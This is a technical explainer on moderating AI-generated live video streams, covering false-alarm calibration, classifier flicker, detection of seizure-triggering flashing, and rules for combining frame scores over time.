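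A single value of $\theta$ is only a rough guide for generated video, because the classifier's behaviour can change when a stream moves from a quiet room to a crowded beach. Some harmless streams may trigger the classifier throughout, while most never do. False alarms would then depend more on a stream's subject than on its length, and an average over all streams would describe neither group well.

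When errors come in long runs, sampling less often saves computing but hardly reduces false alarms. If every run lasts a second, a moderator that scores two frames per second will still hit every run, so it interrupts about as many harmless streams as one that scores all 24. Sampling less often would avoid most isolated errors, which last only a frame or two. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would also remove many of these isolated errors, but it would not help with the beach.

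### More frames in the streaming study

Cao and colleagues measured how false alarms changed when a frame moderator scored more frames of the same 225 harmless streams. The last column below is calculated from the rate at one sample per second, using the formula for independent errors.

| Samples per second | Frames scored per harmless stream | Harmless streams stopped | Prediction if errors were independent |
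|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2 (0.9%) | 0.9% |
| 2 | 11.0 | 2 (0.9%) | 1.6% |
| 4 | 20.9 | 2 (0.9%) | 3.1% |
| 8 | 40.7 | 3 (1.3%) | 5.9% |
| 16 (every frame) | 80.3 | 3 (1.3%) | 11.3% |

Independent errors would have stopped about 25 of the 225 streams when the moderator scored every frame. It stopped three.

However, the counts are small. The 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 3.2% for two streams out of 225, and 0.5% to 3.9% for three. If the true rate at one sample per second were at the bottom of its interval, the predicted rate for every frame would be about 3.2% instead of 11.3%, and 3.2% is compatible with the result.

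The moderator scored the same streams at both rates, which allows a stronger argument. If it kept the same threshold, the two streams it stopped at one sample per second must be among the three it stopped when it scored every frame. If each of those three had contained only one wrongly flagged frame, a moderator that scored 6 of the 80 frames would have had a 7.5% chance of scoring that frame in any one stream, and only a 1.6% chance of scoring it in two or more. The errors therefore probably lasted for many frames.

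This argument fails if the threshold changed between sampling rates. Cao and colleagues tuned all of each defence's free parameters on half of the streams and tested the defence on the other half, so they may have set a new threshold at each rate. A higher threshold at 16 samples per second could by itself have kept interruptions low, even if errors were independent.

Some of the stops may also have been correct, since a harmless prompt can still lead to harmful video. With no defence, the 225 streams contained an average of 0.76 frames labelled harmful, and the frame moderator reduced this to 0.44. To do so, it must have stopped at least one stream that had frames labelled harmful. If real harm stays on screen, the moderator would find it at any sampling rate, which would produce the same flat pattern as a long run of errors.

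The harm labels, whose threshold did not change, provide another check. Cao and colleagues set the threshold on 1,680 chunks from harmless prompts, and 0.89% of those chunks were labeled harmful. If those labels fell independently, about 6% of seven-chunk streams would contain at least one. Of the 225 test streams, 3.1% did. This again suggests clustering, but the 95% interval of 1.5% to 6.3% just includes the rate expected from independent errors.

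Both comparisons suggest that errors cluster, as we would expect, but neither measures $\theta$ precisely. The study also doesn't show that a clip-level classifier raises fewer false alarms. The video language model stopped four of the 225 harmless streams, and the frame moderator stopped three when it scored every frame. These counts are too small to tell which has the lower false-alarm rate.

### Setting the threshold on whole streams

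An operator can avoid estimating $p$ and $\theta$ by calibrating the moderator on whole streams. It runs the moderator on $n$ harmless streams from start to finish and records only the highest score in each. It then sorts these maxima from lowest to highest and uses one of them as the threshold. For a target interruption rate $\alpha$, the right one is the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

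and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is a form of conformal calibration, a family of methods that set thresholds from the ranks of past scores.

Suppose the operator has 999 harmless streams and a target of 1%, so $k$ is 990. If a new harmless stream comes from the same source as the others, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 10, which has a probability of 1%. This doesn't depend on how the scores within a stream are related. A run of 50 wrongly flagged frames affects the maximum in the same way as a single one.

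An alternative is to divide the permitted error rate equally among the frames. This keeps false alarms within the limit, but it is stricter than necessary when errors cluster. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared the two methods on an image generator, which they monitored at 18 steps for signs that it was reproducing a training image. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, dividing the rate among the steps gave 1.7% and 2.1% with two different scores, while calibrating on the maximum gave 5.0% and 4.4%. Both methods caught more than 99% of the copied images, but calibrating on the maximum caught them earlier, and much earlier with one of the two scores.

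Dividing the error rate across steps also takes far more data than using the maximum score. Jing and colleagues needed at least 359 harmless examples to divide it across 18 steps, compared with 19 to use the maximum. By the same formulas, a moderator that scores every frame of an hour-long stream would need more than 8.6 million hours of harmless video to reach a 1% target by dividing the error rate, compared with 99 hours by using the maximum.

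A guarantee of this kind holds on average over all the sets of calibration streams an operator might have collected, and a particular set can give a worse result. Cao and colleagues calibrated a threshold on 112 harmless streams with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but 3.5% of held-out harmless streams crossed it (95% interval 1.4% to 8.7%). In their system, a crossing triggers a closer check and does not itself interrupt the stream. A moderator that stopped streams at that threshold would have interrupted harmless streams at more than three times the intended rate.

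Chance could explain the difference. With 112 streams and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest of the 112 maxima. The 3.5% is probably four of the other 113 streams, and that many would cross whenever the four highest of all 225 maxima fell in the test half, which happens in about 6% of random splits. On streams about three times as long, no harmless stream crossed the threshold at the 1% target.

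An operator who wants protection against an unlucky set needs more streams. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, also set a threshold on the maxima, in their case to decide when an AI agent's work has gone wrong. They chose it so that the false-alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of an unlucky set. This requires

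$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

An operator needs 299 harmless streams for 95% confidence that the interruption rate is below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. If the streams are an hour long, scoring every frame of even the smaller set would cost about $26,000 at AWS's quoted price of $0.001 per image. With the minimum number of streams, the threshold is the highest score in the whole set, so one unusual harmless stream could raise it enough to let a lot of harmful video through.

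The length of the streams matters as well, because a longer stream has more opportunities to cross the threshold. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which applies the same kind of calibration to robots, the guarantee covers only runs no longer than those used to set the threshold. An hour contains 720 five-second stretches, so a threshold that stops 1% of harmless five-second streams would stop 99.9% of harmless hour-long streams if false alarms in different stretches were independent. They are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but testing on five-second streams doesn't show how much lower. For a stream that can run indefinitely, the operator could calibrate on hour-long stretches and treat the 1% as an hourly rate, which would mean about one false alarm every 100 hours.

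The guarantee also requires the calibration streams to resemble the ones that users create. The harmless prompts of Cao and colleagues describe everyday scenes, so a threshold based on them could fail for a service whose users mostly make boxing videos or horror films, even if everything they make is allowed. Changing the generator can also shift the scores. When the researchers moved their system to LongLive without changing its threshold, it sent an average of 6.4 frames of each harmless stream for closer checking, above their budget of 5. An operator therefore has to recalibrate after a model update, and perhaps when users' favourite subjects change.

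### How many stopped streams are harmful

Even a low interruption rate can mean that most stops are mistakes, because harmless streams are usually far more common than harmful ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of streams that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful streams that the moderator stops, and $f$ the share of harmless streams that it stops. The share of stopped streams that are harmful, known as the precision, is

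$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one stream in 1,000 is harmful, and the moderator stops 90% of harmful streams and 1.3% of harmless ones. Cao and colleagues found the 1.3% rate for a frame moderator scoring every frame, and the other two figures are assumptions. Out of 100,000 streams, 100 are harmful and the moderator stops 90 of them. It also stops about 1,299 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,389 stopped streams, or about 6.5%, are harmful.

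The precision is sensitive to all three inputs. As the interruption rate rises across its 95% interval, from 0.5% to 3.9%, precision falls from about 17% to 2%. If one stream in 100 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, precision at a 1.3% interruption rate would be 41%. A service with a good prompt filter will tend to have lower precision during the stream, because the filter has already removed most of the harmful requests.

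The moderator in the original example would have to stop no more than about 0.09% of harmless streams for at least half of its stops to be correct. The study's 225 harmless streams are far too few to show whether any moderator achieves this, since a single mistaken stop among them would give a rate of 0.4%.

Low precision may be acceptable if a stop barely inconveniences the user. A user who can restart a five-second clip loses less than one whose conversation ends without warning. But false stops add up for frequent users. At a false-stop rate of 1.3% per stream, someone who starts 50 harmless streams has about a 48% chance of at least one false stop, assuming that errors in different streams are independent. That assumption is more reasonable for separate streams than for neighbouring frames, but someone who keeps returning to a subject the classifier misreads will face many more false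 stops.

Raising the threshold would improve the precision, but viewers would see more harmful frames. Cao and colleagues measured this tradeoff for a guard that scores the generator's internal state and stops the stream as soon as one chunk crosses the threshold. The guard let through 6.61 harmful frames per unsafe stream when they allowed it to interrupt up to 5% of harmless streams, and 18.82 when they lowered the limit to 1%.

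## Flickering scores and flashing images

A classifier that misreads one frame usually misreads the next, but its score can also jump between two frames that a person can't tell apart. Researchers call this flicker. They use the same word for generated video whose textures or objects change from frame to frame. Flicker can also mean flashing light, which causes seizures in some viewers. These problems can occur together, but they need different solutions. For example, a classifier with steady scores could still miss dangerous flashing.

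### Scores that jump between similar frames

The simplest cause of score flicker is a score close to the threshold. If a moderator acts at 0.50, scores of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49 change the verdict twice. Poor picture quality can also push a score across the threshold. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a study of how to stop image generators from producing unwanted content, describes a test of the nudity detector NudeNet on images with increasing amounts of random noise. NudeNet's confidence was 0.77 without noise and fell to 0.68, 0.51 and 0.25 as the noise increased. With a threshold of 0.6, a moderator would flag such images at the lowest noise level and pass them at the next. A detector may also miss a visible object for a frame because of partial occlusion, a change in lighting or size, or motion blur, according to *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video.

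Scores can also jump sharply when the picture has barely changed. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted photographs by a single pixel. With ordinary crops, the classifier's top label changed for about 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network. When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a larger background, the figure reached about 30%. The 5% to 14% range is a better guide to video that fills the frame.

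Azulay and Weiss trace much of the problem to subsampling. The networks they tested apply the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so moving the image should only move the responses. But to save computation, the networks discard many of the responses. Suppose a network keeps only the even-numbered positions, and one of its detectors responds only when an eye is exactly in the centre of its view. If the eye falls on an odd-numbered pixel, the network discards the response. After many such steps, one of the networks kept only one position in 60 in each direction, so its design guaranteed identical output for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

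### Measuring score flicker

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured flicker as the share of neighbouring frames between which the verdict changes. For one sequence of $n$ frames, this is

$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}[v_j \neq v_{j-1}]$$

Here $v_j$ is the verdict on frame $j$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it didn't. The sequences were artificial, made by altering a photograph slightly at each step. When each step changed the photograph's size, the network ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6%. A second of video at 24 frames per second has 23 pairs of neighbouring frames, so this rate would produce between three and four changes of verdict. However, ResNet-18 was choosing among 1,000 kinds of object, and a moderator that only separates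 safe from unsafe has fewer ways to change its verdict.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a flip rate, which divides a network's flip probability by that of AlexNet, an older network, to adjust for how hard each sequence is. Averaged over ten kinds of alteration, the flip rate was 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 43.2% for the larger ResNeXt-101.

A low flip probability doesn't guarantee a good classifier, because one that calls every frame safe never flips, and some flips are correct because the scene has changed. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports an attempt to separate correct changes from errors in drone footage, where a model labelled every pixel. Labels changed at 30.25% of pixels between sampled frames, and at 26.24% after the researchers corrected for the camera's movement, so most of the changes had some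 other cause.

Measuring accuracy on neighbouring frames avoids rewarding a classifier that is consistently wrong. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) took frames that a classifier had labelled correctly and measured how often it was still right up to a third of a second before or after. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) used a stricter test, with 3,139 sets of frames from real videos. Each set contained a central frame and its neighbours within about 0.3 seconds, and human reviewers removed any neighbour that looked noticeably different from the central frame. A classifier passed a set only if it labelled every remaining frame correctly.

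In one dataset, accuracy on this test was typically 16 percentage points lower than on the central frames alone, and in the other it was 10 points lower. Gu and colleagues found a loss of about 3% for the best classifiers, according to Shankar and colleagues, who attribute the gap mainly to their own worst-frame measure. The gap resembles the difference between per-frame and per-stream false-alarm rates.

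The worst-frame measure suits harmless streams, where one misclassified frame can cause an interruption, but it is too pessimistic for harmful ones, where one correctly classified frame is enough to trigger a stop. If flicker pushes a harmful stream's score below the threshold for one frame, a moderator that scores every frame loses only a 24th of a second. A moderator that samples twice per second and hits that frame has to wait another 12 frames, or half a second.

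A classifier's stability under small shifts and colour changes seems to predict its flicker on ordinary video better than its stability under blur or compression does. Across 24 models, Gu and colleagues found that stability on video had a correlation of 0.97 with stability under small shifts and 0.96 with stability under changes in colour saturation, but only 0.50 for blur and 0.40 for JPEG compression. Consistent with this, Shankar and colleagues found that training classifiers on noisy, blurred or compressed images barely helped.

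### Newer image and language models

Larger training sets haven't removed the sensitivity to shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested widely used models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They found that moving an image by one pixel significantly changed its representation (the list of numbers a model uses to describe it) for about 40% of test images. NVIDIA's filter relies on this kind of representation, but a change in the representation doesn't always change the verdict.

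Changing a network's design can help. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents an image model whose output stays the same for about 99% of small shifts, but it needs more computation. In those shifts, pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other, which doesn't happen when a camera moves. Shifman and Weiss found that 11% of the time, a realistic one-pixel shift could still fool earlier models built to withstand wraparound shifts.

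Language models that answer questions about images are also sensitive to small changes in the image. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images by up to 16 pixels and asked seven models the same questions again. Depending on the model, between 4% and 8% of answers changed, and between 11% and 24% of images had at least one changed answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were no more stable than the small open models. In one example, a two-pixel shift changed a model's answer about whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. The probability behind the answer changed by a large amount rather than just crossing 0.5, so adjusting the threshold wouldn't fix an error like this.

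More recent models also change their answers. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made images slightly brighter or darker and reported that GPT-5.5 changed its answers at a rate of 9.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 at a rate of 21.7%. Two smaller open models changed theirs at rates of 47.6% and 62.4%. The questions required several steps of reasoning, and the researchers found that a model often starts to diverge at a word where two options are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the image changes which option the model picks, and the rest of the reasoning can then lead to a different answer. A moderator that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict could have the same problem.

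These percentages don't measure how often an answer would flip between neighbouring frames. The exposure changes multiplied or divided the image's intensity by roughly 1.4 to 1.6, which is more than it usually changes in a 24th of a second. Jung and colleagues also tried many variants of each image when building their test set. If the percentages count an answer as changed when any variant changed it, the rate for a single variant is lower. For example, in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), text placed over an image was the most disruptive alteration for the small model Qwen3-VL-2B and changed 19.2% of its answers, but 37.6% of images had a changed answer under at least one of the alterations tested.

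We found no study that measures how often a moderation classifier changes its verdict between neighbouring frames of generated video. An operator could measure this on its own streams, with people confirming that the frames look alike. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that models were more often right on images where their answers stayed stable. A moderator could therefore shift a suspicious frame slightly, score it again, and treat a changed verdict as a reason to doubt the result. Smoothing the scores, or using separate thresholds to start and end an alarm, would avoid scoring the frame twice but could delay a stop.

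### Flicker in the generated picture

A generated video can flicker even if every frame looks good by itself. The pattern on a shirt may change slightly in each frame, or the brightness of a wall may pulse. Benchmarks usually measure this by comparing the pixels of consecutive frames. *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video generators, uses the score

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{D}{255}\right)$$

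where $D$ is the average absolute difference between the pixel values of consecutive frames, on a scale from 0 to 255. A frozen picture scores 100, and a video that alternates between pure black and pure white scores 0.

The formula can't distinguish flicker from motion. *From Retouched Images to Paired Videos* (2026), a benchmark for retouching faces in video, notes that two similar measures share this problem and rate a frozen video as perfect. Other benchmarks try to limit the effect of motion. According to *World Consistency Score* (2025), the widely used benchmark VBench measures flicker on static scenes, where any change must be an error. *V2V-Bench* (2026) excludes regions with fast natural motion, and *VC-Bench* (2026) measures the share of the picture that changes sharply.

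The result also depends on which frames a benchmark compares. *Orbia* (2026) takes every second frame of a video that runs at 16 frames per second. If a video alternated between black and white frames, every sampled frame would be the same colour and the video would get a perfect score.

Even large errors may have little effect on an average over the whole picture. *PROVE* (2026), a benchmark for tools that remove objects from video, reports a test in which researchers damaged good clips by dropping frames or replacing them with others from the same clip. As the damage increased, a standard flicker score barely changed and even rose slightly, which normally means less flicker. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a generator with a good flicker score will produce steady moderation scores.

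We found no study that tests whether flicker in a generated picture makes moderation scores less stable. It probably does, since flicker often involves the kinds of colour changes and small shifts that Gu and colleagues linked to unstable verdicts. But the size of the effect is unknown, and some changes of verdict would be correct. If a generator turns a phone into a gun for two frames, a good classifier should react to them. To test the effect, researchers could score a set of clips before and after removing the flicker with software, and ask people whether the content of each frame had changed.

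### Flashing that can trigger seizures

A classifier can't detect dangerous flashing from one frame because the danger comes from how fast the light changes. Broadcasters and web designers have had numerical limits on flashing for years. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes the broadcast limits in *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023). The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes web standards, explains its limits in *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)*. Both define a flash as a pair of opposing changes in brightness, such as an increase followed by a decrease.

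| | ITU (television) | W3C (web pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness change that counts | 20 candelas per square metre or more, if the darker image is below 160 | 10% of maximum brightness or more, if the darker image is below 80% |
| Number of flashes allowed | Three in any one second | Three in any one second |
| Area that may flash more often | Up to 25% of the screen | Up to 25% of any 10-degree field of view |
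| Red | Any change to or from saturated red counts | Any pair of opposing changes involving saturated red counts |

The brightness limits match on a standard television with a peak of 200 candelas per square metre, since 20 is 10% of the peak and 160 is 80%. For brighter images on high-dynamic-range screens, both organisations instead use a limit based on relative contrast.

The area limits differ much more. W3C's limit is a quarter of a 10-degree field, which it approximates as a rectangle of 341 by 256 pixels on a screen of 1,024 by 768. The limit is therefore less than 3% of the screen, compared with 25% under the ITU guidance. W3C adapted television rules for people who sit closer to their screens, so its limit is more relevant to a generated stream in a browser.

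The ITU also warns that flashing for more than five seconds might be a risk even when it stays within the limits. Its guidance covers some striped patterns, which a moderator can recognise in a single frame. More than five pairs of light and dark stripes may be harmful if they cover over 40% of the screen, or over 25% if they flash or change direction.

Suppose a stream alternates black and white frames at 24 frames per second. Each flash takes two frames, so the viewer sees 12 flashes per second, four times the limit. A moderator that samples every twelfth frame, starting at frame 0, receives only black frames, so the stream looks like a constant black screen. If sampling started one frame later, every sample would be white.

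Sampling every eleventh frame would give the moderator alternating black and white images, but only about 2.2 of them per second. A program that counted flashes in those samples would find 1.1 per second and pass the stream. Scoring all 24 frames each second with a frame-level classifier wouldn't help either, since it would receive 12 plain black images and 12 plain white ones. The harm depends on their order. If all 12 black frames came before the white ones, the brightness would change only once.

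A benchmark's flicker score cannot replace counting flashes. A one-minute video in which a black screen flashed in this way for one second would still score about 98 out of 100 on the WBench formula.

A video language model may also miss the flashing. *Time Blindness* (2025) tested models on videos whose content is visible only through changes over time. Four models, including GPT-4o, scored 0% at every frame rate from 1 to 30 per second. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) found that models reliably detected a frame replaced with noise but generally performed near chance at detecting swapped neighbouring frames. Neither study tested flashing, and a whole screen turning from black to white is much more obvious than the patterns in *Time Blindness*. But a short program can measure brightness directly, so a moderator has little reason to depend on a language model for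 this.

The program needs to keep data from earlier chunks. With chunks of three quarters of a second, a stream could flash twice at the end of one chunk and twice at the start of the next. Neither chunk would break the limit by itself, but the viewer would see four flashes within a second.

The moderator also needs to act before the viewer sees the frames. W3C warns that a seizure could start before most users could turn the flashing off. An automatic moderator is faster, but at 12 flashes per second the fourth flash is over within a third of a second. If the moderator needed another half-second to stop the stream, the viewer would see six more flashes.

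### Holding back each group of frames

Freeman (2025) built a filter that checks live video for flashing before release, described in *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ*. The filter extends Media over QUIC, a draft protocol for delivering live video. A server called a relay sends each group of frames to an analyser, which may be another server or a viewer's device. Viewers who have turned on the filter receive the group only if the analyser approves it. Other viewers get the stream with no extra delay.

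Freeman's detector compares the brightness of evenly spaced pixels in consecutive frames. If enough of them have brightened by more than a set amount, it records a jump. The filter rejects a group of frames if two jumps are close enough together to indicate at least 10 flashes per second. In a test with one-second groups from a webcam, the filter added 994 to 1,005 milliseconds of delay. When Freeman introduced a strobing light, the filtered video appeared to pause until the strobing stopped.

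Freeman tested this toy detector on one local machine and reports no rates for missed flashing or false alarms. The trigger is also looser than the official limits, so a light flashing five times per second could pass even though the limit is three.

Nearly all of the delay came from waiting for a one-second group of frames to finish, not from analysing it. A generator that produces a whole chunk at once would avoid most of that wait. With a generator that emits single frames, a program could avoid waiting for a group by counting the flashes in the past second and withholding any frame that would complete a fourth. It could repeat the previous frame instead of ending the stream. ITU describes a gentler option for highly sensitive viewers, a filter in the receiver that weakens rapid brightness changes but adds some blur.

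## Combining scores over time

A moderator can filter out isolated errors by using several scores before it acts. The viewer keeps watching while the moderator waits, so reducing false alarms this way usually increases exposure to harmful content. Aggregation rules differ in which past scores they use and how quickly old scores stop counting.

### Maximum, mean and vote

The maximum rule reacts at least as fast as any other rule with the same threshold. But a single wrong score can trigger it, and it doesn't flag a stream whose scores stay just below the threshold for an hour.

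Averaging the last $n$ scores smooths out the flicker:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=t-n+1}^{t} s_i$$

The average also dilutes brief harm. If harmless frames score 0.1, a single frame at 1.0 raises a 24-frame average only to about 0.14. At the start of a stream, when the window isn't full yet, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a study of monitors for language models, divides by the number of scores received so far. The first average is then just the first score, so it is as noisy as a score that hasn't been averaged.

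A vote counts how many of the last $n$ frames reach a threshold $h$, and the moderator acts when at least $m$ of them do:

$$\sum_{i=t-n+1}^{t} \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge h] \ \ge\ m$$

With a threshold of 0.7, a score of 0.99 counts no more than one of 0.71, and 0.69 counts for nothing. Voting works very well against independent errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames and the moderator requires three of five. The probability that a given group of five produces a false alarm is

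$$10(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + 5(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00001$$

or about 0.001%. If the errors are fully correlated, all five frames are wrong together or right together, and the rate stays at 1%. Real video is somewhere between the two, because errors come in runs.

Even if errors are independent, the vote has many chances to fail during a live stream. At 24 frames per second, an hour of video contains about 86,400 overlapping groups of five frames. A false alarm would begin about once every two hours, compared with once every four seconds if a single flagged frame were enough to trigger one.

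Requiring three flagged frames delays the stop by at least two frames, or a twelfth of a second at 24 frames per second. If a chunk's frames arrive together, voting within the chunk adds no delay. But if each chunk lasts 0.75 seconds, a rule that requires three harmful chunks acts at least 1.5 seconds later than a rule that requires one. A burst of harm that spans fewer frames or chunks than the rule requires never triggers it.

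Exponential weighting replaces the fixed window with a gradual decline:

$$\tilde{s}_t = a s_t + (1-a)\tilde{s}_{t-1}$$

A larger $a$ gives more weight to the newest score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with $a = 0.5$ for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. On video at 24 frames per second, that setting would give 94% of the weight to the latest four frames, or a sixth of a second. To give the same weight to the latest second, $a$ would have to be about 0.11, and one frame could then raise the average by at most 0.11.

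A moderator that covers or pauses the picture also has to decide when to show it again. With a single threshold, a flickering score could cover and uncover the picture many times a second. Separate thresholds prevent this. The moderator might cover the picture when the score reaches 0.7 and uncover it only when the score falls below 0.4:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \ge 0.7 \\ 0 & \text{if } s_t < 0.4 \\ c_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

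Here $c_t$ is 1 while the picture is covered. The rule makes the cover switch on and off less often, but it doesn't prevent the first false alarm, because a single high score still covers the picture.

### Running sums

None of these rules distinguishes a stream that has been slightly suspicious for a minute from one that has been slightly suspicious for a second, unless the window is a minute long. A cumulative sum does, without storing the old scores:

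$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

The sum $W_t$ starts at zero. A score above the reference value $k$ raises it, and a score below $k$ lowers it. It never falls below zero, so a long harmless opening can't offset later harm. The moderator acts when $W_t$ reaches a limit.

For example, one short sequence of frame scores might contain a spike (0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2), while another is borderline throughout (0.55, 0.60, 0.58, 0.62). With a reference value of 0.45 and a limit of 0.5, the running sums are as follows.

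| Frame | Spike: score | Spike: sum | Borderline: score | Borderline: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The spike brings the sum close to the limit, but the low scores after it bring the sum back down. The borderline sequence crosses the limit at its fourth frame. A maximum rule with a threshold of 0.7 does the reverse, and the other rules can side with the cumulative sum if their settings are suitable:

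| Rule | Spike | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, threshold 0.7 | Stops at frame 2 | Doesn't stop |
| Mean of four frames (full window only), threshold 0.5 | Doesn't stop (0.40) | Stops at frame 4 (0.59) |
| Three of the last four frames at 0.5 or above | Doesn't stop (one vote) | Stops at frame 3 |
| Exponential weighting from zero, $a = 0.5$, threshold 0.55 | Doesn't stop (peak 0.50) | Stops at frame 4 (0.56) |
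| Cumulative sum, reference 0.45, limit 0.5 | Doesn't stop (peak 0.45) | Stops at frame 4 (0.55) |

Which result is right depends on what the frames showed. The maximum rule was the only one to flag the 0.9, which is correct if that frame contained a real glimpse of nudity, and the only one not to flag the borderline frames, which is correct if they came from a harmless beach scene. Four neighbouring frames cover a sixth of a second and look almost the same, so their scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A cumulative sum can therefore turn a mild, persistent misreading into a false alarm.

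The choice of reference value therefore matters a great deal. If a scene steadily scores 0.44, the sum stays at zero, but if it steadily scores 0.46, the sum rises by 0.01 per frame and reaches the limit after 50 frames, or about two seconds. The right limit also depends on the sampling rate. If the moderator scores twice as many frames of the same scene, the sum rises twice as fast, although the scene is no more harmful.

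A cumulative sum can also be slow to fall after the scores drop. Ten seconds at a score of 0.9 would raise the sum to 108. If the scores then fell to 0.2, the sum would need another 18 seconds to drop below the limit, so a moderator that only covers the picture needs a separate rule for when to show it again. *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Doshi and Yilmaz, 2020) uses a similar running sum on security footage. It treats an event as over once the sum has fallen for several frames in a row, for example five, and then resets the sum to zero.

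### Why the best rule depends on the score distributions

Statisticians have studied this tradeoff since long before generated video, as the problem of detecting a change in a sequence of observations. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field, traces the cumulative sum to a 1954 paper by Page. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, explain its optimality by comparing the worst-case average delay of all rules that meet the same standard for the average number of observations before a false alarm. Lorden showed in 1971 that the cumulative sum approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal at any false-alarm level.

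The theorem assumes that observations are independent and follow a known distribution $f$ before the change and a known distribution $g$ after it. The optimal rule adds up the logarithm of the likelihood ratio $\Lambda_t = g(s_t)/f(s_t)$, which measures how much more common a score is among harmful frames than among harmless ones. The simple version above adds up $s_t - k$ instead.

How strongly a score indicates harm depends on how often harmful and harmless frames receive it. Suppose 10% of harmful frames score about 0.6. If only 2% of harmless frames on a service do, the ratio is 5 and the score is good evidence of harm. On a service for horror films, 20% of harmless frames might score about 0.6. The ratio is then 0.5, so the same score is evidence that the frame is harmless and should lower the sum. A rule that always adds $0.6 - 0.45$ for this score would raise the sum on both services.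 An operator can estimate the two distributions from labelled frames, but the estimates can become outdated as users and generators change. Neighbouring frames are also not independent. *Robust Online Detection in Serially Correlated Directed Network* (2021) reports that two conventional monitoring rules raised false alarms on correlated data, while a version designed for correlation did not.

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule uses the same ratio in a different way:

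$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\Lambda_t, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

The cumulative sum measures the evidence since the most suspicious starting point, while the Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds the evidence for every possible starting point. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that the Shiryaev–Roberts rule has the shortest average detection delay when the change comes very late and the monitor has restarted after many false alarms. These conditions resemble a long stream in which harm is rare, but the proof again assumes independent observations and known distributions.

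### Rules for unknown distributions

Several groups have tried to do without known distributions. *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) estimates the distributions from the data and allows each observation to depend on earlier ones. Doshi and Yilmaz measured how far each object in a frame lay from examples in normal footage and subtracted a value that only a small share of normal examples exceeded. Their false-alarm bound holds as the amount of normal footage grows without limit.

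Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, go further and give false-alarm bounds that hold without large-sample approximations. Their running example is a change in the average of a bounded quantity, such as a score between 0 and 1. In a simple rule of this kind, the operator chooses a value $\mu$ that the average harmless score shouldn't exceed and replaces the likelihood ratio with

$$\Lambda_t = 1 + \lambda(s_t - \mu)$$

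where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the rule reacts. For harmless frames, this factor averages at most 1, so $R_t$ rises by at most 1 per frame on average. It therefore takes at least $A$ frames on average to reach a limit of $A$.

This makes it easy to calculate how much longer detection takes when an operator wants fewer false alarms. An operator that wants at least 100 hours between false alarms at 24 frames per second sets $A$ to 8.64 million. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, every frame that scores 0.9 multiplies the evidence by 5, and the rule stops the stream within 10 such frames. If the operator accepted a false alarm every hour, 100 times as many, the rule would need 7 frames, which is only an eighth of a second faster. Borderline frames that score 0.3 would take up to 23 frames to trigger the 100-hour rule, just under a second.

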